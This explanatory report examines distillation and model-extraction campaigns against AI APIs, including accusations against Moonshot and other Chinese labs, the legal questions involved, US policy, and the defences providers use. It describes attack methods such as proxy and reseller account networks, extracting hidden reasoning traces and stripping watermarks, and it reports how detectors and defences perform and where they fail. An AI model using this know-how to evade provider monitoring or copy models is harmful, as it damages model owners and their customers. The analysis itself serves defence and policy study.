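Moonshot had already faced a more public accusation. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's new model Fable to develop its own Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that could switch quickly between access methods. Johnson notes that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew.

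*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a joking reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian said that since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a world record.

The two-week timeline in the joke is evidence against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, because Moonshot describes K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody trains a model that size from scratch in two weeks. But a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on a rival's answers at the end of training. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot that summer, 250,000 exchanges a day, collecting as many examples as DeepSeek used for its distilled models would have taken a little over three days. That leaves about eleven days for training and testing, which is tight but possible.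 MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours shows how quickly a company can start collecting once its system is running.

So the dates rule out a large role for Fable but allow a limited one, for which the public evidence is thin. The agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable. But Anthropic, which would have the records, names only Opus, another of its models, as the target in its account of Moonshot's campaign. OpenAI's case doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the activity there peaked more than a week after K3 came out.

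### The Chinese replies

Xian's post is one employee's remark, not a company statement. Moonshot hadn't answered CyberScoop's request for comment on the accusation about Fable when the article was published. Moonshot says on its website that K3 performs close to the frontier but still trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

On September 9, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the American allegations about distillation were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of applying a double standard and trying to suppress competition. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the US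 acted against Chinese AI companies on these grounds.

This reply combines a denial with a defence. If distillation of American models is normal, then Chinese companies presumably do it, and only the scale and the means remain in dispute. The defence covers training on another model's answers, but not using false identities or stolen payment cards to get them, which Anthropic alleges happened.

Beijing has also made the same accusation against US AI firms. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) carries a report from July 27, five days after Kratsios's post. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which undermines the idea that knowledge flows only one way. But the Chinese companies published those models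 for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. But the scale only shows that the companies expected the answers to be useful, and doesn't measure how much their models improved. Alibaba could have sent 151 million requests because it depended on Claude, or because Claude was cheap to use for everything from training data to routine programming.

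Anthropic makes a more moderate claim, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its interest in this claim goes beyond protecting its product, because it supports US export controls on advanced chips. Rapid Chinese progress is an argument that the controls don't work, but that argument is much weaker if the progress came largely from distillation. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so it sees the campaigns as a reason to keep the controls.

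Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of the House, told CyberScoop that China can stay six to twelve months behind the US while spending 5% to 10% as much (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This is Harrigan's view of Chinese strategy, not a measurement.

Several researchers think such claims go too far. Shen reports that AI experts called the accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless" and complained that the officials hadn't justified them. Some of them pointed to technical innovations in K3. A more general reason for doubt is Interconnects' earlier point that reinforcement learning takes computing power no API can supply.

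Kratsios also said in his post that Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers that were either newly acquired or located in Thailand. These servers contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If so, Moonshot's progress depended on hardware as well as on other companies' models.

The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers could do this with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the outcome. Public evidence suggests that several of them likely used American models heavily, particularly for coding and tool use. It is much less certain that they would have been far behind otherwise. The distillation results described earlier suggest that the benefit varies a lot with the size of the student model and the kind of skill, so a single figure for China's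 overall progress wouldn't mean much.

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged distillation as stealing, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist of American intellectual property. Google also describes model extraction as a form of intellectual property theft. The Chinese government and many AI researchers regard distillation as normal. In February, after Anthropic's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported a similar dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

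The two sides agree that distillation can be legitimate. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and Anthropic calls distillation a widely used training method. Anthropic objects to covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission. Whether a campaign broke the law depends on how the company got the model's answers and which law the model's owner relies on.

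Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. The experts in Shen's article argued that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so using it can't be intellectual property theft. US copyright protects works by human authors, and text generated by a model on its own generally doesn't qualify. A student model trained on such text doesn't contain the teacher's weights or code, which the owner might be able to protect.

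Trade-secret law may be more useful. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a rival's product and study how it works, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. An ordinary answer is hard to call secret when the AI company sends it to any paying customer. A reasoning trace that the company hides is more likely to qualify, and someone who opened thousands of accounts under false names to get it would have trouble calling that reverse engineering. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these points.

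Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Google's terms of service forbid distilling Gemini without permission, and Anthropic says the February campaigns broke its terms and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and the customer who did may be a fake identity created by a reseller. A company that won in an American court might still find it hard to collect damages from a defendant in China.

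Some of the alleged conduct, such as using a stolen card or API key, would be a crime whatever the purpose. This makes fraud the least controversial part of the accusations, but it covers only some of the activity. A developer that paid with its own money, gave its real name and trained on the answers would have committed no fraud, and the model's owner could complain only that it had broken the terms of service.

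American AI companies also face accusations of hypocrisy, because they trained their models largely on text and images from the internet, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. Many of those people are now suing. Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught for this reason. The comparison is fair as a matter of consistency, but the two groups have different legal claims, which could both be good or both fail. Writers and artists can rely on copyright in work they made themselves, whereas an AI company has to rely mainly on terms that its users accepted.

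### What the US government has done

As of mid-October 2026, the US government had mainly issued warnings. In an April memo, Kratsios accused China of coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. That same month, two House committees announced that they would jointly investigate Chinese AI models in American products and also examine distillation. The advisory followed in September.

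The strongest measure under discussion is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put Chinese developers on the list over distillation by October and had no comprehensive policy on the subject. Listing could make chips and other American technology harder for a company to get, but it would not stop the company from sending queries through a reseller.

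Congress has at least two bills to consider. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urged Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and called for Entity List sanctions. She argues that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones more time to make their models safe. Her argument depends on the disputed assumption that Chinese developers would fall well behind without answers from American models, and on American companies using the extra time for safety.

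The other bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is more modest. Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed it in October. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the sharing common among developers of open models. The definition would give American companies and agencies a common standard for deciding which campaigns to count as attacks, though it would not by itself make anything illegal.

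## Which defences work against which actors

Each control that companies use to protect their APIs relies on the attacker lacking something, such as a password, a believable identity or enough time, so it does little against anyone who has it. Some controls protect only the model, and one protects only the people in its training data.

### Passwords and separate networks

Authentication checks who is calling before the API answers. A password would have kept strangers off most of the open Ollama servers that LeakIX and Rapid7 counted. Authentication doesn't stop anyone who holds a valid credential, whether an authorised user or an intruder who stole it. Short-lived keys reduce the risk from theft, because a key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in old code.

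Network separation limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine they control. The bank could put its fraud model on a part of the network that only the payments program and the investigators' computers can reach. Someone who took over a marketing account would then have to break in a second time to reach the model. LiteLLM lacked this separation. Its security scanner ran in the same environment as the passwords for publishing new releases, so an altered scanner was enough to expose them.

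Neither measure affects the clerk, who is authorised to use the system. The bank has to restrict the queries authorised staff can make to limit what they learn. The clerk's test depended on entering a neighbour's payment from last year. If the system scored only payments awaiting a decision, and filled in the details itself, the clerk could no longer run that test but could still do the job. Copying the model would also be much slower, since nobody could choose the inputs. A public API can't work this way if its customers pay to enter inputs of their choice.

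### Logs that name a person

The bank can record who sent each query and why, which is most useful against insiders. A log doesn't stop anyone by itself, but it can deter employees who expect someone to read it, because they have more to lose than a stranger with a throwaway account.

It works only if the log identifies a person. The retailer's staff share one API key, so the retailer would need to send a staff identifier with each query.

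Somebody also has to review the log, and random checks catch little. Suppose the clerk opens the neighbour's account and five others for comparison. If the bank reviews 1% of all account openings at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the six is

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%$$

If the bank instead lists every account lookup that doesn't match a customer's request or an open case, all six appear. Nothing in the model's own log would look odd, so the bank has to compare it with the account log. This also creates a privacy risk, because a detailed record of whom the staff looked up is itself sensitive.

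Intruders and criminals are harder to deter with logs because their queries appear under a stolen or false name. The logs can still help investigators work out what the attackers took.

### Identity checks and account limits

The provider of a public API can ask for proof of identity and cap how much each account can send. *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains. A cap that reduces this number should therefore make the copy worse, or at least delay it.

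Usage limits are hard to set at a level that hurts copiers more than customers. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Alibaba averaged about 27 per account per day. With a cap of ten a day, the operation would have needed almost 69,000 accounts instead of 25,000 to keep up that pace, but many ordinary programmers would reach the cap every morning.

Bans can do more than caps, if they come quickly. When a copier pays $A$ for an account, sends $m$ exchanges before the provider closes it and pays $c$ for each exchange, the average cost is

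$$\text{cost per exchange} = c + \frac{A}{m}$$

At the earlier prices of $5 for an account and $30 for a verified identity, each new account costs an attacker $35. At 27 exchanges a day, that adds about 4 cents to each exchange if the account lasts a month, $1.30 if it lasts a day, and $17.50 if it lasts two hours, which is long enough for about two exchanges. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. Those accounts were probably busier, since two ordinary questions would give a provider very little evidence of an attack.

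Resellers weaken all these defences because they replace banned accounts and spread the cost over many customers. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the networks had exploited most.

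Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has also required anyone who connects third parties directly to its models to get its approval, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A company that only builds a model into its own app is exempt. Transfer stations already broke the rules and are unlikely to apply, but OpenAI can now close a reseller's accounts without showing that one of the reseller's customers was copying a model.

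OpenAI now bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated copying, and the number rose sharply over the summer. It closes whole networks of accounts, aiming to make copying slower and more expensive and to reduce how much material copiers get, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The number of bans is a poor measure of success because it also rises when copiers open more accounts. The amount of data they still get would be a better measure.

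### Returning less detail

A provider can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. If the bank returned only "accept" or "refuse" instead of a probability, copying its model would take many more queries, as Tramèr and colleagues found, and an attacker couldn't run the likelihood-ratio test for membership, which requires the probability. This affects everyone who uses the API, including the clerk and an intruder with a stolen key. The bank could still show the probability to investigators, who can read the files anyway.

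Returning only a label instead of a probability would make the bank's output less useful to the retailer. With a probability, the retailer can accept a 20% risk on a cheap book and refuse it on a television, but with only a label it has to use the bank's cut-off for both.

Language model providers most want to hide the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check the queries and the answers, including any values the model passes to other software. The API also ties each trace to the conversation that produced it and discards the trace if someone changes the earlier messages.

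OpenAI tested these protections with six attacking models, which saw only what an outside user would see and could change their approach as they went. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the average success rates were:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, protections at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

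The two columns differ in both the model and its protections, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new protections. Because a copier would choose whichever target is easier, the fairest comparison is between the highest number in each column, 54.0% and 0.9%, a 60-fold improvement. To collect 800,000 traces, as many examples as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, a copier would have needed about 1.5 million attempts before and would need about 89 million now. That is still fewer than the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, but the copier would have to make them without losing its accounts.

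Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that similar measures cut the data harvested by copiers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim about the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers, and Anthropic can only count the copiers it recognises.

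### How much hiding the reasoning helps

OpenAI also tested whether the traces are worth protecting. It had an Astra-class teacher model do programming and defensive security work, then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and ran them on two tests of cybersecurity skill. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

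| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Student of summaries | Student of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Most | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Most | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | Little | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Most | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Most | 30.6% | 38.4% |

"Most" is about 520,000 weighted tokens and "little" about 16,000. The student model trained on full traces did better on both tests when it had a large token budget for reasoning. It did worse with a small one, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

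Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a defence can look stronger than it is if researchers test the student straight after distillation, because a real copier would probably keep training it. OpenAI's results partly support this. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on full traces scored about nine times as high as the other student before reinforcement learning, but only a quarter higher afterwards. But on ExploitBench, the gap grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points. OpenAI did only light reinforcement learning, so neither result shows what would happen after a long training run.

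Anthropic found a similar difference in programming. According to 许, student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a standard coding test, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries alone are therefore still enough to train a capable model.

These defences also hurt honest customers. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. An engineer who can't read it may notice the problem only after the model has deleted something. Under OpenAI's new rules, a program that shortens or edits earlier messages can also lose the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and sometimes gives a worse answer.

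Blocking also has drawbacks. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24. At that rate, a company sending a million legitimate requests a month could pay for up to 1,000 that got no answer. Anthropic says it has also turned away paying copiers whose traffic totalled trillions of tokens. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate. This makes its 0.2% figure harder to judge, because a system that refused every request would score even better.

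### Monitoring traffic

One question from a copier usually looks like anyone else's, so monitoring has to consider many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding and compare a batch of new queries with batches of normal ones. If $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two queries, the score is

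$$\bar k(\text{new},\text{new}) + \bar k(\text{normal},\text{normal}) - 2\,\bar k(\text{new},\text{normal})$$

Suppose half of a service's normal queries are about cooking and half about programming, and that similarity is 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. A new batch with the same mix scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A batch entirely about programming scores 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The detector raises an alarm when a batch's score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparisons between normal batches, so it needs no examples of attacks.

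In tests on 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic, using batches of 1,500 queries, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches when attackers sent 10% of the queries, and 59.0% when they sent 5%. In theory, the detector's score grows with the square of the attackers' share, so a provider that doubles that share by grouping related accounts makes the signal four times as strong. Providers therefore have a good reason to look for links between accounts before testing their queries.

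Those results probably overstate how well the detector works, because much of the normal traffic came from narrow collections such as film reviews and news, while many of the attack queries came from Wikipedia text or medical questions. It is harder to tell someone copying the model from an ordinary user when both ask about the same subject, such as programming.

A broader test came in October. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and tested ten defences, including this detector. They tried the detectors on two of the attacks, in batches of only 50 queries:

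| Detector | Attack with generated questions: caught | Attack with ordinary questions: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June detector (MMD) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

The false-alarm rates come from four normal batches, so PRADA's 25% means it wrongly flagged one. The difference between the attacks is much clearer. The first attack wrote its questions from templates and follow-ups, which gave them a recognisable pattern, while the second used a collection of mostly real users' prompts. The June detector picked up an unusual mix of questions rather than an intention to copy. Larger batches might have helped, but the suspicious users OpenAI saw on July 24 and 25 averaged about four requests each, far too few for a typical account to fill even a batch of 50.

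This is why the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring accounts and networks as well as prompts. They suggest looking for accounts whose usage doesn't match the intended use of their subscription, new accounts that immediately use their maximum, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each. The drawback is that companies would share more information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

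Even a low false-alarm rate produces a lot of work. A service with 100 million queries a day would have about 67,000 batches of 1,500, and a 0.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms a day. If ten batches a day contained an attack and the detector caught them all, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Some innocent traffic also closely resembles copying. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI and other developers offer business customers tools for distilling custom versions of their models.

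Monitoring works best against someone who needs many answers from the model, usually a competitor. It misses the clerk's five payments and comes too late to protect the bank's original logistic regression.

### Altering the answers

A provider can give a suspected copier answers that make poor training data instead of blocking the copier. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillation attempts so that the campaigns gain less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method, which changes how the model chooses its next token so that student models learn less from its reasoning, while the model itself remains about as capable.

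Liu and colleagues tested this method and two others. They trained students with 7 billion weights on 1,000 answers from a teacher with 72 billion, then measured the students' average accuracy on six tests:

| Type of attack | Normal answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers to ordinary questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Imitating answers to generated questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
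| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 points, and two of the nine student models did slightly better with the altered answers. None of the methods worked well against all three attacks.

But this experiment is weak evidence about a campaign with millions of exchanges. When the researchers trained a student to imitate a different teacher's answers to ordinary questions, it scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. If a hundred times as many answers made no difference, the students were probably learning little from them on these tests, and altering the answers can't stop a student from gaining an ability it wasn't going to gain anyway.

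Altering answers also has the most troubling side effects of any control. A customer who is blocked by mistake can complain, but one who secretly gets worse answers may not find out. If a provider wrongly suspected 0.1% of a million customers, it would mislead 1,000 people, some of whom might be using the answers for medical or engineering work. Altered answers can harm bystanders even when the provider suspects the right customer. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, so those customers would have received any altered answers too.

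For these reasons, altering answers makes sense only when a provider has strong evidence against an account, and in those cases it can often ban the account instead. Unlike a ban, altered answers may not prompt the copier to replace the account immediately. However, the agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect, so they may notice the changes.

### Watermarks

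A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours those tokens. A student trained on enough of this text may come to favour them too. The teacher's owner can then count how many of the $T$ tokens in the student's output are on the favoured lists. If that number is $G$, and lists cover a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test is

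$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, a text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250 by chance. If it contains 300, $z$ is about 3.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in 8,000 texts.

A watermark could provide evidence against a company that sells a copy of the model, even if the company bought the answers from a reseller, but it doesn't prevent copying. It doesn't help against a clerk or against a fraudster who keeps the copy private. Text watermarks also don't apply to the bank's fraud model, which returns a number.

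The evidence that watermarks survive training is poor. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of watermark on student models produced by three attacks and found no reliable signal. One test, called Radioactivity, gave a *p*-value of about 0.00000003 for a student whose training data contained a watermark, but it gave almost exactly the same value for a matching student trained without it. An owner who relied on this test could therefore confidently accuse an innocent company.

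The researchers also tested DuFFin, which needs no watermark and checks whether a finished model answers a set of questions as the teacher does. They compared each of three copies with each of four models that weren't copies. DuFFin gave the copy the higher score in only 2 of the 12 pairings, which is worse than guessing. The highest-scoring model came from the same family as the teacher, so the test may have been detecting similarities between models in that family.

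The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks, which process the answers before training to weaken a watermark. Most of the watermarks left no clear trace in the student models, so there was little to remove. The more disruptive attack lowered the students' accuracy by 5 to 11 points. A better watermark might therefore still be useful, since trying to remove it could make the copy less accurate, but none of these three would be safe to use as the only evidence in a lawsuit.

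### Differential privacy

The controls so far limit who can query a model or what comes back. Differential privacy instead limits how much the model can depend on any one training record. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

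$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the main guarantee fails. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the weights in one training step and then adding random noise.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models on which an attacker's test would flag a particular customer. The left-hand side is then the test's true-positive rate for that customer, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

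$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, the limits for a test with 0.1% false positives are:

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members the test can catch | Highest probability after a flag, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit | 99.97% |

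The likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4% of members at this false-positive rate on one set of pictures. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no test could identify more than 0.27%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives a cap of 298%, which guarantees nothing, and a second inequality, which swaps members and non-members, lowers the cap only to 99.97%. The added noise may still defeat known attacks, but a bank that advertises "differential privacy" with $\varepsilon = 8$ has not proved that it will.

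The guarantee holds against the clerk, the retailer, a stranger and even an intruder who steals the weights, because it comes from the training and not from a limit on the API. It doesn't help if the intruder reaches the investigation files, or if the system looks up a customer's current payments for each query.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the bank protects each payment with $\varepsilon = 1$ but trains on five payments by the same customer, the guarantee for that customer weakens to $\varepsilon = 5$. A test with 0.1% false positives could then detect up to 15% of such customers. The guarantee weakens much further for a famous book that appears in thousands of documents.

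Inferences about people in general, like those from the warfarin model, remain possible. The noise also makes the model less accurate, often most on rare cases. This is a serious problem for a fraud model, because new kinds of fraud are rare at first.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about individual training records, so it does not stop someone from copying how the model behaves. If the bank trained its logistic regression with differential privacy, the noise would change the weights once, before anyone sent a query. The API would still return exact probabilities computed from those weights, and a caller could solve for them with the same 21 queries as before. The caller would then have a copy of the bank's model, though the copy would reveal no more about any customer than the original does.

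### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require security appropriate to the risk, rather than a fixed list of these controls. That risk depends partly on who can reach the model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, applied this idea to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people never meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use.

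The opinion accepts that a model available only to employees may need a different level of testing and resistance to attack from one that anybody can query. When the bank opens its API to the public, its old assessment is no longer enough, even though the model's weights are unchanged, because the bank now has to consider an unknown number of people using unknown methods.

Because its clerks know so much about customers, the bank shouldn't assume that an internal model needs little protection. The public API might need better monitoring, while the internal one might need stricter limits on what staff can enter.

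In its guidance, the UK's ICO similarly asks organisations to assess whether people who may have access to the model could identify anyone in the training data. For a model behind an API, it suggests monitoring queries for signs of an attack, suspending suspicious users and limiting how many queries each user can send. An organisation that shares the whole model must also plan for attacks that use the weights, which query limits cannot prevent.

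These duties protect people, not the model's owner. If a competitor copied the bank's model without learning anything about its customers, the bank might have a claim against the competitor, but the bank wouldn't necessarily have broken data-protection law. A company can therefore meet its privacy duties and still have weak protection against copying.

### Controls and actors compared

The table assumes that insiders are using their own accounts, and that criminals and competitors are using a public API.

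| Control | Insider | Intruder | Organised criminals | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and network separation | Little effect on authorised staff | The main defence, unless credentials are stolen | Little effect once they sign up | Little effect once it signs up |
| Limits on which inputs a user can choose | Strong against tests on chosen people | Useful if the server enforces them | Rarely practical | Rarely practical |
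| Per-user logging | The best deterrent, if someone reviews it | Helps mainly after the event | Weak, because names may be false | Weak, because names may be false |
| Identity checks and account limits | Little effect | Can limit the use of a stolen key | Raise costs, but resellers weaken them | Slow collection, but resellers weaken them |
| Less detailed outputs | Hinder copying and membership tests | The same, unless the intruder reaches the weights | Make a filter harder to copy | Hiding reasoning reduces the benefit of copying |
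| Traffic monitoring | Misses a handful of queries | Can expose heavy use of a stolen account | Can expose heavy use, but not small tests | Most useful when it links many accounts |
| Altered answers | Unsuitable, because staff rely on the answers | Possible, but blocking is safer | Possible, but may harm resellers' customers | Small and uneven effect in tests |
| Watermarks | No effect | No effect unless a copy becomes public | Little effect on private copies | Possible evidence later, but unreliable so far |
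| Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ | Limits membership inference, not copying | The same, even with stolen weights | The same | Doesn't prevent copying |
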